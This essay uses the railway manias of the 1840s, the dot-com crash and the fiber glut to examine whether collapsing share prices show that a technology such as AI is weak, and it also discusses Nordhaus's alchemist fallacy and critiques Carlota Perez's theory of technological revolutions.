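Much of the money invested during the manias went on lines that Britain hardly needed, though people who defend bubbles as socially useful often cite the railways. Rival companies built duplicate routes, and established companies added poor branches to keep competitors out. An 1849 inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway found that the lines it had planned before the mania were earning 7 percent. Those authorized in 1845 were earning 0.6 percent, and those authorized in 1846 less than 0.1 percent.

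The historian William Quinn told Harford that financing railways through a bubble left Britain with "a very inefficiently designed rail network", which still causes problems. Much of continental Europe relied on central planning instead. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that Britain's network was inefficient but suspects that a central planner in the 1840s would have done even worse, because very few people at the time understood how railways affected growth.

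There was also fraud, most famously by George Hudson, a member of Parliament known as the "railway king". He controlled four of the largest railway companies in Britain. He paid existing shareholders' dividends with money raised from new investors, and he had his companies buy his own shares from him for more than the market price. He was exposed in 1849 and eventually fled to France. One of his companies was the York and North Midland, in which Charlotte Brontë had invested.

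False dividends like Hudson's would have misled anyone who valued a railway by what it paid shareholders. But fraud cannot explain most of the crash. The allegations against Hudson came out almost four years after share prices peaked, and according to Campbell, inquiries into companies outside Hudson's control found few major problems.

### Did people understand railways better than AI?

Odlyzko is unimpressed by comparisons between railways and AI. He told Harford that people at least understood how railways worked and what they were supposed to do, but that with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality".

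This is a good objection for the 1840s. Trains had been carrying passengers for more than a decade, their speed was easy to measure, and a new line would do the same job in another place. Railway investors could hardly have been badly mistaken about capability, so the overpricing must have come from the other links between capability and price. Much of what AI investors are paying for has not been built yet, so a mistake about capability could also cause overpricing. The railways therefore show that shares can be overpriced without the technology being overrated, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely it is that AI is overrated.

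The objection is weaker for the 1830s, when people knew how a locomotive worked but not how the public would use it. In 1835 the newspaper John Bull doubted that "decent people" would agree to travel by train, and thought that many of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's passengers had come out of curiosity. Supporters and opponents both expected railways to reduce the demand for horses, but railways increased it because passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations. Knowing how the machines worked did not guarantee good engineering forecasts either. The atmospheric railway, which used air pressure to move trains, looked promising but was never widely adopted.

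Odlyzko's remark also combines understanding how AI works with knowing how well it works. Researchers cannot fully explain how a large language model arrives at an answer, but they can often check whether the answer is right. An investor in AI mainly needs to know how reliable the systems are at useful tasks and how quickly they are improving. Researchers can test both without a complete theory of how the systems work. But designing these tests is harder than timing a train, and no one can run them on systems that don't exist yet.

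### What could an observer have concluded in 1850?

In April 1850, railway shares were about two-thirds below their peak. An observer could reasonably, and correctly, have concluded that investors had paid too much in 1845 and that many of the newest lines would never earn a decent return. In 1855 The Economist praised the railways as engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

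Share prices in 1850 gave no reason to think that trains were slow, dangerous or little used. The shares had been worth nearly three times as much five years earlier, and the trains had not become worse since. Prices were also an unreliable guide to future profits. After the crash of 1837, Sir Henry Parnell, a politician who wrote on finance and had built roads, reported a general opinion that few of the railways would ever repay their investors, but investors who kept their shares did well. Someone who remembered this in 1850 might have expected another recovery and would have been disappointed.

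Revenue and accident figures were much better evidence about the railways themselves. Government statistics, collected systematically since 1843, showed passenger and freight revenue rising every year through the crash. Accident figures showed that trains were far safer than coaches. An observer could have concluded from these that railways worked and that people wanted them, but could not have known how far the network would spread. At the height of the boom, the satirist William Aytoun had published a story about swindlers promoting a railway through a desolate Scottish valley. Some readers took it to be about a real proposal for a line through Strathfillan, in the Highlands, which had two railways by 1894.

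## What did the dot-com crash show about the internet?

British railway revenue kept rising after railway shares collapsed in 1845, and internet use kept rising after internet shares collapsed in 2000. The internet is a closer parallel to AI in one respect, because its investors had much more room to be wrong about the technology itself. Locomotives were familiar machines by the 1840s, but most people who bought internet shares in the late 1990s had been online for only a few years, and few founders of internet companies had built one before.

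### The rise and fall of the Nasdaq

The Nasdaq Composite tracks the shares on the Nasdaq exchange, which lists many American technology companies. It closed at 1,005 on August 9, 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It peaked at 5,132 on March 10, 2000, and by September 23, 2002 it had fallen 77 percent to 1,185, a loss that Goldfarb and Kirsch put at $4.4 trillion. An index of 400 dot-coms (companies that did business through a website) rose tenfold from the end of 1997 to March 2000, then lost 80 percent in nine months.

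The Nasdaq did not close above its 2000 record until April 2015, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series *NASDAQ Composite Index* (FRED, 2026). Adjusted for inflation, it did not recover until January 2018. Yet even at 1,185, the index was 18 percent higher than on the day of Netscape's share sale. Judging the internet by the index would mean concluding that the internet became five times as good in under five years and then lost nearly all of that improvement. Economists still dispute whether changing expectations about dot-com profits could explain the whole episode without assuming that investors were irrational.

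### eToys and Amazon

eToys sold toys through its website. At $86 a share, the company was worth $7.7 billion, 35 percent more than Toys "R" Us, the leading chain of toy shops. Goldfarb and Kirsch put its 1999 revenue at $30 million, which Toys "R" Us took in every day. Its chief executive, Toby Lenk, said that eToys was losing money on purpose to build its brand, and that revenue was growing by 40 percent a month.

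If investors wanted a return of 10 percent a year, eToys would have needed a constant annual profit of $770 million, starting immediately, to justify its $7.7 billion price. At the 6.2 percent profit margin of Toys "R" Us, that would have required $12.4 billion of sales a year, more than Toys "R" Us itself sold. If eToys had earned nothing for the first ten years, it would have needed sales of $32 billion a year after that.

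At Lenk's growth rate of 40 percent a month, eToys would have reached $12.4 billion a year within 18 months. It would also have outsold all the shops in America combined in less than three years, so investors had good reason to doubt that the growth could last.

People bought toys on the eToys site, but the company struggled to make money. It was growing fast in a low-margin business, had to build warehouses before it knew how much it would sell, and needed investors to keep covering its losses. Its shares had fallen to $6.25 by November 2000 and were worth nine cents when it shut down in March 2001.

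Amazon's shares fell almost as far, from a closing price of about $107 in December 1999 to about $6 in the autumn of 2001, a drop of 94 percent. Over the same two years, Amazon's annual sales nearly doubled, from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion. Jeff Bezos reported in his early 2001 letter to shareholders that Amazon had served 20 million customers in 2000, up from 14 million in 1999.

Amazon was also losing money, but it had borrowed about $670 million from European investors in February 2000, a month before the market peaked. It survived and made its first full-year profit in 2003. Its sales reached $34 billion in 2010, about what eToys would have needed after ten years to justify its stock price, but Amazon had to sell almost everything, not just toys, to reach that figure.

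### Did people stop using the internet?

Official statistics on American shopping and home internet connections cover most of the crash. Nobody collected official traffic figures after 1994, so the ones here are estimates by Odlyzko, the historian of the railway manias, who was a researcher at AT&T during the boom.

| Measure (United States) | Near the peak | During the crash | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
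| Nasdaq Composite | 5,132 (March 2000) | 1,185 (September 2002) | 2,653 (end of 2010) |
| Online retail sales per quarter | $5.6 billion (first quarter of 2000) | $11.3 billion (third quarter of 2002) | $44.3 billion (fourth quarter of 2010) |
| Online share of retail sales | 0.8% (first quarter of 2000) | 1.5% (third quarter of 2002) | 4.6% (fourth quarter of 2010) |
| Homes online | 41.5% (August 2000) | about 50% (September 2001) | 71% (October 2010) |
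| Homes with broadband | 4.4% (August 2000) | 9% (2001) | 68.2% (October 2010) |
| Internet backbone traffic, terabytes a month | 10,000–16,000 (December 1999) | 80,000–140,000 (December 2002) | 900,000–1,550,000 (mid-2008) |

None of these measures of use fell when share prices did. Online sales doubled while the Nasdaq was losing 77 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026). They rose in every quarter of the crash, though by only 0.1 percent in the third quarter of 2001, which included the September 11 attacks. Annual sales grew by 24 percent in 2001 and 30 percent in 2002.

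Online sales did eventually fall, by about 10 percent in the second half of 2008, but Americans were also spending less in ordinary shops during the financial crisis. The online share of all retail sales therefore held steady at 3.6 percent, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026). Both series begin in the last quarter of 1999, so they don't cover the earlier years of the boom.

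The number of users grew too. The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that more than 100 million people worldwide were online by the end of 1997, and by 2010 the total was about 2 billion. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration counted 143 million users in September 2001. That was 26 million more than 13 months earlier, and most of those months fell in the worst part of the crash.

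The number of homes with internet connections grew more slowly after 2001, according to NTIA's *Digital Nation* (2011), but this was partly because so many homes were already connected. Many households were also replacing a slow connection with a fast one. The share with broadband roughly doubled between August 2000 and 2001, based on a comparison of figures from that report and NTIA's *New Commerce Department Report Shows Broadband Adoption Rises Digital Divide Persists*.

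In August 2000, nearly nine in ten homes with internet access still used dial-up, which sent data over an ordinary telephone line. At 28,000 bits per second, a typical modem speed, a four-megabyte song took about 20 minutes to download. Businesses that depended on fast connections were therefore years too early. Investors who backed them overestimated what the internet could do for customers in 2000, even if they were right about what it would do by 2010.

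### Was internet traffic doubling every 100 days?

Investors in telecommunications companies believed a false claim about how fast internet traffic was growing. In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that traffic had been doubling every 100 days. Journalists, analysts and executives repeated the claim for years. In a 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen traced it to UUNet, an internet subsidiary of the telecommunications company WorldCom.

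If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, as was claimed, it would have grown about 12.5-fold a year. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated in October 1998, well before the Nasdaq peaked, that traffic was only about doubling each year. Over four years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by about 25,000, and the estimated rate by 16.

Coffman and Odlyzko had to piece their estimate together, because most internet providers kept their traffic figures secret. Both also worked for AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom. But a study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, which drew partly on their work, also put growth close to 100 percent a year. The consulting firm RHK estimated 200 percent, still far below the 1,155 percent implied by doubling every 100 days.

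A reader could have used existing data to reject the widespread claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts from the end of 1994, when the government-funded backbone (the main long-distance links of the American internet) carried about 15 terabytes a month. At the claimed rate, traffic would have grown 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold by the end of 2000. Even shared among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that would come to 1.5 million bits per second for each of them, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

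The claim was roughly true in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the public online and traffic grew by about 1,000 percent a year. People kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed. People familiar with UUNet also told Dreazen that the company routinely counted the capacity of its cables as traffic. WorldCom said that the figure had referred to capacity and denied meaning to mislead anyone.

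Confusing capacity with traffic was particularly dangerous because companies were adding capacity in response to the claim that traffic was growing very fast. If a company then reported its new cable capacity as traffic, its own construction would appear to confirm the claim.

Optimists replied that new capacity would create its own demand. The analyst Jack Grubman compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is. Odlyzko had some evidence against this from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. In December 1998, SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic rose briefly, but not by much, and over nearly five years it grew at a steady 88 percent a year, even as SWITCH kept adding capacity. One academic network can't represent every user, but SWITCH's users had been short of bandwidth, so if the optimists were right, their traffic should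 have jumped to fill the new capacity.

### The fiber glut

Telecommunications companies spent about $90 billion at the height of the boom laying fiber-optic cable, which carries data as pulses of light through thin strands of glass. Meanwhile, engineers found ways to send many colors of light through one strand at once, with each color carrying its own stream of data.

*Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) compared the supply of long-distance transmission with demand for it from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. The miles of long-distance fiber in the United States increased 5-fold, and advances in transmission increased what each fiber could carry 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore increased about 500-fold, but demand increased only about 4-fold.

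Total demand for bandwidth grew much less than internet traffic because the internet was only a small part of that demand. In 1997 the internet used about 10 percent of the bandwidth of American long-distance networks. Telephone calls used 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent a year, and private data lines used another 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year. If total demand starts at 100 units and internet traffic doubles each year, then after four years the internet uses 160 units, telephone calls 66 and private lines 173. The total is 399 units, about four times the original. Investors exaggerated how fast the internet was growing and then applied that rate to the whole network.

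The equipment did at least as well as anyone had promised. Odlyzko wrote that technology "successfully met the challenge posed by unrealistic business plans". That success helped ruin the investors, because improvements in transmission made the glut far larger and reduced what owners of fiber could charge.

By 2002, companies were using only 2.7 percent of the fiber installed in the United States, according to figures Dreazen took from the research firm TeleGeography. The price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65 percent a year over the previous two years, to about an eighth of its earlier level. Most of the long-haul data companies filed for bankruptcy. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost more than 95 percent of their value.

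The low usage figures make the waste look worse than it was. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that glass fiber is cheap compared with digging a trench and buying the right to dig it. A sensible company therefore lays many more strands than it needs and leaves the extra ones "dark", without the equipment to send light through them, until demand grows. Networks also need spare capacity for busy periods and breakdowns. *Data Networks are Lightly Utilized, and will Stay that Way* (Odlyzko, 2003) puts the usual utilization of internet backbones at only 10 to 15 percent and says that this is not a symptom of waste.

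Collapsing prices and a string of bankruptcies make a real shortage of fiber unlikely, but some people denied that there was a glut. eWeek's *Study Fiber Glut Running Out Fast* reported a study by the research firm TeleChoice, which found that 63 percent of the fiber routes it examined between major American cities were at or near capacity. The cables with equipment attached could have been nearly full even if there was plenty of unused, or "dark", fiber beside them.

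The glut also lasted. In May 2005, *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* (Young, 2005) reported that about 85 percent of American fiber was still dark, and that companies were using less than 5 percent of total capacity, about the same as in 2001. Traffic had grown enormously since then, but engineers had kept increasing how much each fiber could carry. Fiber lasts much longer than the chips in an AI data center, so its owners could wait for demand to grow. But Odlyzko's impression is that they never lit much of the fiber from around 2000, because better fiber came along. Companies sometimes pulled the new fiber through empty pipes left over from the boom.

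Investors could lose their money even in a company that forecast traffic correctly. Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, planned on traffic doubling every year, as Odlyzko learned when lawyers consulted him after the crash. It expected competitors to struggle to get the special cable, ships and permits they needed. Competitors got them without much trouble, and they built far too much because many of them expected traffic to grow far faster. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. It had also made other mistakes, including an expensive expansion on land, and had accounting problems.

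The fiber glut is the strongest evidence from the dot-com years for inferring capability from price. Investors overpaid largely because they believed an exaggerated claim about something measurable, the growth of internet traffic. Someone who saw telecommunications shares collapse in 2001 and concluded that the industry had exaggerated this growth would have been right. But the same person could easily also have concluded that the internet had stopped growing, when its traffic was still doubling every year. Distinguishing exaggerated growth from no growth required measuring the traffic, as Coffman and Odlyzko had done while prices were still rising.

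### Which predictions failed?

Many well-known predictions that the internet would disappoint came before the crash and were not based on share prices. In a 1995 article for Newsweek, the astronomer Clifford Stoll scoffed at the idea that people would soon shop and read newspapers online. He described how he searched for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar, got hundreds of files, and needed 15 minutes to sort through them. Although this was a fair test of the internet in 1995, it was a poor guide to what the internet would later do, because search engines improved.

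Krugman made a bolder prediction in the magazine Red Herring in June 1998. He wrote that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other, and that its economic impact by 2005 would be "no greater than the fax machine's". By Odlyzko's estimates, monthly traffic in the spring of 2005 was about 60 times its level at the end of 1998. Krugman had underestimated what people would do online, much of which, such as shopping, did not require them to have anything to say. Share prices were still rising when he wrote, so he was not drawing his conclusion from a crash.

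In December 2000, after nine months of falling share prices, the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, suggested in a headline that the internet might be "just a passing fad". The article covered a report by researchers from Virtual Society, a British project. They had found that many teenagers were using the internet less, that millions of people were giving it up, and that online shopping had a limited future. By the mid-2020s, about a quarter of British retail spending was online.

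The newspaper at least had the right kind of evidence, about what users did rather than what investors paid. Some people had tried the internet and given it up. But far more were trying it for the first time, and home connections were still slow and expensive. A forecast of user numbers is unreliable if it counts only the people who leave or assumes that the product won't change.

People with much better data made mistakes too. Odlyzko was right in 2002 that traffic was growing vigorously, but he predicted that most of it would come from people downloading files to keep, not streaming video. Streaming now accounts for most internet traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko thought in *Growth of the Internet* that if traffic kept doubling, supply and demand for capacity might be roughly in balance within a few years, but the glut was as bad as ever in 2005. Level 3's chief executive told analysts in 2000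 that the supply of fiber could not possibly meet demand, and in 2005 he told Young that conditions would improve within quarters, not years.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, made a more durable skeptical argument. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), he argued that computers and the internet were less important than electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. American productivity, or output per hour of work, had been growing faster since 1995. Gordon calculated that the lasting part of this improvement came entirely from making computers and other durable goods, and that there was none in the rest of the economy, which made up about 88 percent of the total.

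He also explained why the internet might do little for productivity. Much of what people did online replaced something they were already doing, such as ordering from a catalog. Companies often built websites to keep customers from going to a competitor, which could be very valuable to each company without increasing total output. People also have only so many hours a day to spend in front of a screen, however cheap computers become.

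Gordon's calculation soon looked wrong, because productivity kept growing quickly for several years after the crash, including in retail and other services, where he had found no lasting improvement. But growth then slowed sharply, from an average of about 2.5 percent a year between 1996 and 2004 to about 1.3 percent between 2004 and 2012, by his later estimates. It had averaged about 2.3 percent for eight decades after 1891, while the economy was absorbing the inventions he considered greater. These statistics leave out most of the value of free services such as search engines and online maps, so they understate what users gained. Still, Gordon was more accurate about productivity than people who expected the boom's growth rate to last.

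Gordon never claimed that the internet did not work. A website can take an order perfectly and still add little to the country's output if the customer would otherwise have placed the same order by telephone.

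## How can a technology succeed while its investors lose money?

Railway companies and dot-coms went on gaining customers for years after their shares collapsed. Their investors had misjudged costs, traffic and timing. More generally, a technology can do much better than its investors because other companies copy it once it works, and competition between them passes most of the benefit to customers.

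### How competition gives the benefit away

Suppose a company builds a machine that can do a job for $1 that used to cost factories $10. While it has no competitors, it can charge $9, so factories save $1 on each job and the company makes $8. Then a rival copies the machine and charges $8. The two keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above $1. By then factories save almost $9 on each job and the machine makers earn almost nothing. The machine works as well as before, and more factories can afford it.

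A company can slow this down with a patent, a trade secret or a product that becomes more useful as more people use it, but it seldom keeps all the gains. In *Kindleberger Cycles* (2021), a study of why stock markets keep producing manias, the economist Randall Morck observes that Alexander Graham Bell did reasonably well out of the telephone, but other people made far more by finding uses for it.

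The Yale economist William Nordhaus concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) that American producers captured only a minuscule fraction of what society gained from new technology between 1948 and 2001. The 2004 version of the paper estimates the fraction at about 2.2 percent, while Harford gives it as 3.7 percent. By either figure, everyone else gained far more than the innovators, about 44 times as much by the first and 26 times as much by the second.

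Nordhaus's 2.2 percent combines two numbers. Innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the benefit, and competition then reduces their profit by about a fifth each year. In a simplified calculation with a 10 percent discount rate, a benefit of $1 a year forever is worth 1/0.10, or $10. A profit that starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks by 20 percent annually is worth 0.07/(0.10 + 0.20), or about 23 cents, which is 2.3 percent of $10.

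This is an average for most of the American economy over half a century, and a company with a strong monopoly can keep far more. Nordhaus also leaves out the ordinary return any investment must earn. Studies of research and development (R&D) that include it find that innovators keep a larger share. According to Morck, companies typically earn 10 to 15 percent a year on their R&D, while the economy as a whole earns well over 40 percent. That would mean companies keep about a quarter of the benefit.

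A company's value depends heavily on this fraction. Suppose a technology yields $100 billion of benefit a year forever, and investors discount future earnings at 10 percent. If its makers keep 20 percent of the benefit, they earn $20 billion a year and are worth $200 billion. If they keep 4 percent, they earn $4 billion a year and are worth $40 billion. An investor who bought in at the higher value loses 80 percent if the makers turn out to keep only 4 percent, even though the technology can do exactly what the investor thought it could.

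### Cars, airplanes and horses

The investor Warren Buffett gave the best-known real examples in *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999), a few months before the Nasdaq peaked. He says he wholeheartedly believes in the information revolution, then explains why that is no reason to buy shares in it. Americans had started at least 2,000 makes of car, but by the 1990s only three American car companies were left, and none of them was a wonderful investment. About 300 companies made aircraft between 1919 and 1939, and only a handful survived. As of 1992, he says, the country's airlines had made zero combined profit since the beginning of aviation.

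A count of failures is a crude measure of what investors lost, because one big winner can make up for many small losers. The airline figure is a better measure because it includes the winners. It still understates the loss, because investors who earned nothing over decades could have earned interest on government bonds.

Buffett advises investors to ask how long a company can hold off its competitors, not how much its industry will change society. For example, shares in the National Bell Telephone Company soared once Western Union agreed to stay out of the telephone business. Buffett adds that the losers from a new technology are sometimes easier to pick than the winners. America had 21 million horses in 1900 and 5 million in 1998, so an investor who foresaw in 1900 what cars would do might have done best by betting against horses.

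### Profits that arrive late

Investors can also lose money on a technology whose makers eventually keep a good part of the benefit, if the profits arrive too late. Suppose that every payment a company will make to its owners arrives five years later than they expected. At a discount rate of 15 percent, which is not unusual for a risky young company, the company is worth 1/1.15⁵, or about 50 percent, of what they thought. At 5 percent, it would still be worth about 78 percent. Delays therefore reduce the value of new and uncertain businesses the most, and those businesses are also the most likely to be late.

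This illustration assumes that the company survives the wait. Amazon did, partly because it had borrowed heavily just before the crash. eToys ran out of money, so its shareholders did not benefit from the toys Americans were buying online ten years later.

Higher interest rates can do the same damage without any delay. Buffett points out that the Dow Jones index of leading American shares stood at 874.12 at the end of 1964 and 875.00 at the end of 1981, so shareholders gained almost nothing apart from dividends. Over those 17 years, American output rose by 370 percent in money terms, partly because of inflation. Buffett mainly blames interest rates, because the yield on long-term government bonds rose from just over 4 percent to more than 15 percent.

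### The converse error

People who infer from a bubble that AI is weak are treating a price as a measure of a technology. The converse error is to infer from a technology's success that its price is justified. This inference also depends on an unstated premise, that the technology's makers will keep enough of the benefit, soon enough, to repay someone who buys at today's price. The premise is sometimes true, but showing that the technology works does not establish it.

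Nordhaus calls a version of this the alchemist fallacy. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold expects to get rich, but if everyone else learns how, gold becomes as cheap as lead. Nordhaus blames this fallacy for the bubble in internet and computer shares in the 1990s. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, an NBER summary of the research, suggests only that part of the bubble might have arisen this way. That caution seems right, because investors in fiber-optic cable were also badly wrong about how fast internet traffic was growing.

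Eric Schmidt came close to the converse error when he doubted that there was an AI bubble because software always uses up computing capacity. Even if it does, the owners may have to sell that capacity for less than it cost them. Internet users also found many uses for bandwidth, but at prices so low that most of its suppliers went bankrupt.

AI companies might do better than the alchemist. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that they will use their own technology to become drug developers, health care providers or makers of driverless cars. An alchemist can do very well by quietly making gold, but only while the recipe stays secret. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* (November 2025), by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, notes that the best AI model often keeps its lead for weeks rather than years.

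### Carlota Perez's theory

The examples so far show how investors can lose money on a good technology, but not why this happens repeatedly. Carlota Perez, a scholar of innovation, offers an explanation in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She divides the last 250 years into five technological revolutions. Each is a cluster of related inventions, usually with a cheap new input, such as oil or microchips, and a new infrastructure. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) gives dates for each revolution.

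| Revolution | Begins | Bubble | Crash and recession | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771 | British canals | 1797–1801 | "Great British leap" |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | British railways | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | Construction abroad, financed from London | 1890–95 | Belle Époque in Europe, Progressive Era in America |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | The 1920s boom in America | 1929–33 (Europe), 1929–43 (America) | Postwar boom |
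| Computing and telecommunications | 1971 | Internet and telecoms in the 1990s, finance and housing in the 2000s | 2000–03, then 2008 to an unknown date | Still to come |

A technological revolution begins when the industries of the previous one run out of room to grow. These industries reach that point at roughly the same time, so profits shrink across much of the economy and investors look for something new. This starts the installation period, in which investors fund new infrastructure and many experiments, while older industries and their workers suffer.

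Perez distinguishes financial capital, which its owners hold as money and can move, from production capital, which companies have tied up in making things. A carriage maker in 1908 had workshops, craftsmen and customers to protect, but his banker could lend to a car company instead. Perez therefore expects finance to lead a technology's early decades, and she says in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025) that fairly unregulated finance is indispensable for finding out what a new technology can do.

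The two kinds of capital separate late in the installation period, which she calls the frenzy. The first investors' spectacular gains draw in others who hope to copy them. While prices are rising quickly, investors can make more by reselling shares than from dividends, so they lose interest in what the companies earn. This ends in a crash. In the recession that follows, angry voters push governments to regulate finance and share the gains more widely. If they succeed, the deployment period begins. Companies that make things take over from financiers and spread the technology through the economy, using infrastructure that the bubble left behind.

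If Perez is right, a crash is normal for a technology that works, and someone who sold railway shares in 1850 thinking that railways had failed would have been making a predictable mistake. Other theories imply something similar, including one by the economists Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which investors stay rational throughout.

### Objections to the theory

Perez's theory rests on only five cases. In a mostly admiring review of her book, also titled *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2003), the physicist Bertrand Roehner warned that a theory with more than five adjustable parts can be made to fit any five cases. He also wanted more numbers, since most of Perez's tables contained only descriptions. Perez chose her cases because they were revolutions, so they cannot be used to estimate how often investor manias form around technologies that fail.

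Crashes were also so common that Perez's scheme could fit some of them by chance. Morck's history lists crashes in 1825, 1836–37, 1847–48, 1857, 1873 and 1893, about one every 14 years. The installation periods in the table lasted between 15 and 29 years, and a period of that length starting at a random date in the nineteenth century would usually include a crash. The scheme treats the crashes of 1848 and the early 1890s as turning points between periods, but not those of 1857 or 1873. Britain's third railway boom, which ended in the crashes of 1866 and 1867, falls in the middle of what should have been a golden age under the scheme.

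The dates of the fifth revolution are the most problematic. The crash and recession lasted between two and 14 years in the first four revolutions, but in the fifth they began in 2000, and the golden age had still not arrived a quarter of a century later. It looked much closer in the early 2000s. Stratechery credits Perez with seeing, in 2002, that the internet was in transition to a golden age, and in January 2003 Roehner, using her terms, placed the economy in the first phase after the turning point. By 2022 Perez was writing about a "long delayed golden age". The list of her *Articles and Blogs* mentions six reasons for the delay, mainly China and a global financial system that has become disconnected from production.

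Those reasons may well be correct. But if the theory allows a delay of any length as long as someone can explain it afterwards, the golden age's failure to arrive by a particular date can't count against it. Perez also holds that a golden age comes only if governments act, so if one never comes, its absence can be blamed on governments instead of the theory.

Perez built on an older theory about which economists had raised similar doubts. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1939 that clusters of inventions drive economic waves lasting about 50 years. Simon Kuznets replied in 1940 that Schumpeter had not shown that either the waves or the clusters existed. Perez dropped the claim that output rises and falls in long waves and looked instead at how technologies spread. This avoids Kuznets's objection but removes the part of the theory that was easiest to test.

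Perez and Murray Leach write that nobody can judge frameworks like theirs as correct or incorrect, because each divides history to answer a different question. They compare their five revolutions with other scholars' schemes, including one with two "machine ages", several with three industrial revolutions and one with four. That is a reasonable defense of the theory as a way to organize history, but a much weaker defense of using it to predict what will happen to AI.

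### Where Perez puts AI

Many people use Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions to predict what will happen to AI. *In the Press*, a page on her website, lists dozens of articles from 2025 and 2026 that mention her, with titles such as "AI Bubble? A Necessary Prelude to a Golden Age". The usual argument is that AI is a technological revolution in its frenzy phase, so a crash will come, followed by a golden age of AI.

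In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024), Perez describes AI as a revolutionary technology within the computing revolution that began in the 1970s, rather than a technological revolution of its own, because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. She compares it to plastics, which spread through almost every industry from the 1930s but were part of the age of mass production. She also treats electricity as one branch of the age of steel. She thinks AI could help prepare a sixth revolution, perhaps one based on biotechnology and new materials.

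This removes most of the support for the popular forecast. The computing revolution had its great bubble in the 1990s, so if AI belongs to that revolution, the theory does not predict a separate cycle for it. Likewise, the theory does not require plastics to have gone through their own frenzy, crash and golden age.

Perez has somewhat encouraged the forecast that a golden age would follow an AI crash. She told John Thornhill of the Financial Times that she had "not seen a golden age happening without a crash", and warned that a bursting AI bubble could set off even larger upheavals. But the computing revolution has already had two crashes by her count, in 2000 and 2008, and neither produced a golden age. Her theory gives no obvious reason why a third would. In 2024 she wrote that the technology for a golden age was ready but the politics were not, a problem that better AI models would not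 solve.

The forecast also assumes that AI is good enough, which is what it is supposed to show. A crash leads to a golden age only if the technology is good enough, so we would have to know this about AI before applying the pattern. Lü Peng makes this point in an article on Perez's website, warning that the bursting of a bubble is an endpoint rather than a turning point if the technology never becomes good enough to be viable.

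AI may not fit the pattern. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026 that in Perez's account companies build too fast and revenue comes too slowly, whereas AI companies' revenue was growing at a historic rate alongside their spending. If that continues, AI will not closely resemble the canals and railways, although fast-growing revenue does not guarantee a profit.

### Are bubbles useful?

Some writers go further than Perez's admirers and argue that society should be grateful for bubbles. In November 2025, Ben Thompson thought AI was obviously in a bubble. OpenAI had agreed to $1.4 trillion of deals on reported revenue of $13 billion. He expected the bubble to end in a recession and bankruptcies but still hoped it would prove worthwhile.

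An innovation can be worth more to society than it earns for its inventor. Suppose that a research project would return 8 percent a year to the company that pays for it and 30 percent to society, and that investors insist on 10 percent. Prudent investors turn it down, and society misses out on the 30 percent return. If a mania convinces them that the project will return 15 percent, they fund it and are disappointed to earn 8 percent, but society still gets its 30 percent. Morck suspects that this is why countries with mania-prone stock markets grew rich. He argues that patents and government subsidies, the usual remedies for underinvestment, often work badly.

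Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, in their 2024 book *Boom*, add that a bubble coordinates people. An online shop needs customers who are online, but people have little reason to buy an internet connection until there is something to do there. When everyone believes in the same future, they build its parts at the same time. Thompson gives an example from 1999, when Microsoft was fighting Netscape for the browser market and added a feature that let a web page update without reloading. This later made it possible to do office work in a browser.

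Hobart and Huber apply this only to what they call inflection bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will be very different from the past. They contrast these with bubbles like the one in American housing before 2008. But investors can bet on a very different future that never arrives. Whether a bubble is the useful kind depends on how good the technology turns out to be, which is what people disagree about while the bubble lasts. Hobart agreed with Thompson that the book was an exhortation, and said he hoped readers would quit their jobs halfway through it to start something crazy.

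It is hard to know what would have happened without the bubble. Much of continental Europe planned its railways centrally, while Britain's bubble left it with an inefficient network. Thompson writes that today's internet was built on fiber laid by companies that went bankrupt, but Odlyzko doubts that much of that fiber was ever used. Thompson also suggests that virtual reality has disappointed because it never had a bubble. Meta's virtual reality division had spent $83.2 billion since late 2020 and taken in $10.8 billion. Those figures also fit a simpler explanation, that few people want to wear a headset. They show, too, that a rich company can spend heavily on an unproven technology without a bubble.

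Morck found few attempts to add up the gains and losses. One model he cites, by Kevin Lansing, implies that a technology bubble is worth its costs if society's return on the technology is more than 2.5 times investors' return. By Morck's figures, corporate R&D exceeds that ratio. If society earns 40 percent, the ratio is 2.7 when companies earn 15 percent and 4 when they earn 10 percent.

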